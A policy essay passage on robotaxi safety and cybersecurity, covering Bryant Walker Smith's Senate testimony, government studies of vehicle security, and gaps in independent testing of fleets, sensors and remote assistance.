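Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, testified at the same hearing as Peña. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) proposes judging whether the company behind a driverless car deserves trust, because the car's safety is hard to measure before it has driven millions of miles. A trustworthy company explains what it is doing and why it considers that reasonably safe, admits its failures, and repairs the harm they cause.

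Whether a company is trustworthy is a sensible test for many purposes, and Cruise would have failed it, but it works less well for security. An honest company can have a flaw it does not know about, and an attacker can exploit that flaw however candid the company has been. The public is more likely to hear about an attack afterwards if the company is trustworthy.

Smith's other proposals apply better to security. He wants a safety case to be a "living document" that people question and update for as long as the car is on the road. In his written answers, he adds that a credible safety case must plan for attacks as well as failures and disasters. He also asks whether the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require companies to keep their safety cases up to date or only to have one when they sell a new vehicle. A safety case from the day of sale would be of little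 use against an attack invented a year later.

Smith told the senators that federal agencies need more "hackers", meaning people who can take a system apart and question the assumptions behind it. His description of NHTSA suggests it has few staff available for such work. He compares the size of its total staff to that of one Amazon warehouse, and says a single McDonald's has more workers than the agency's automated driving team.

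There is good evidence that such people would be useful. In December 2024, a federal advisory committee with Smith as vice-chair warned that driverless cars could fail at dark traffic lights while a power cut slowed their contact with remote staff. Waymo's cars had almost exactly this problem in San Francisco a year later. Smith credits Waymo with explaining what went wrong, but objects to the company calling the blackout exceptionally large when it affected only part of one city. An earthquake or a regional power cut would be much worse.

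He makes a similar complaint about the space under the car. After the Cruise crash, he assumed every developer would equip its cars to detect a person there. Waymo's cars have since killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that make him doubt that Waymo did. He points out that a child or a bomb could be under a car next.

Like Smith, Waymo's Peña wants Congress to require safety cases and to create a national database of crashes and miles driven. But Peña wants one set of national rules to replace the differing state ones, while Smith wants states and cities to keep the power to restrict the cars. Waymo's Safety Board, which approves releases, consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives.

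### Government studies of vehicle security

Public bodies have studied the security of connected and driverless vehicles in general, but not how well a particular robotaxi fleet resists attack. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Transportation had not yet defined its role in responding to a real attack on vehicles. In 2021 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's research centre examined the AI in driverless cars. They warned about altered signs and other deceptive inputs, and recommended that developers systematically test the security of their models, including after release.

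The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, carried out a threat analysis and risk assessment for trucks whose remote operators suggest points to drive through while the automated driving system keeps control. Several companies provide similar remote assistance, but the team worked from a general design and did not attack any company's system.

The *ENCODE Work Package 7.3 Final Report* by TRL, a British transport research organisation, reviewed ways to protect remotely operated vehicles. The measures favoured in the published literature were detecting intrusions, encrypting data, checking every user's identity and bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. The companies' letters to Markey describe most of the same measures, so outside researchers and developers broadly agree on the basic defences. However, identity checks and encryption do not stop a malicious employee.

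### What no outsider has publicly tested

No outside assessor has published the results of an attempt to break into a working robotaxi service, including its servers and remote assistance. Outsiders have attacked Tesla's cars and components, but the test benches used in hacking contests do not include the network that directs a fleet. Motional's work with TÜV SÜD may have come closest, and its results would still be worth publishing.

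Auditors have given even less attention to attacks that deceive the sensors. None of the announced reviews mentions altered signs, false lidar signals or false GPS. Academic researchers have been able to use stickers to test ordinary production cars because anyone can rent such a car. A robotaxi passenger cannot see how the car's software interprets a sticker, so a useful test needs the operator's help.

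Outsiders also have to take the developers' word for their driving test results. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo has a sound process for building its safety case, but Waymo did not say that the auditors had rerun any of its collision avoidance scenarios or checked the scores. An auditor could rerun 200 randomly chosen scenarios, add 50 that Waymo's engineers had never seen, and check whether the software did much worse on the new ones.

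Remote assistance would be the easiest place to start. TÜV SÜD's staff have already spent several days watching Waymo's agents at work, and they could supervise a test in which agents deliberately give a car bad advice.
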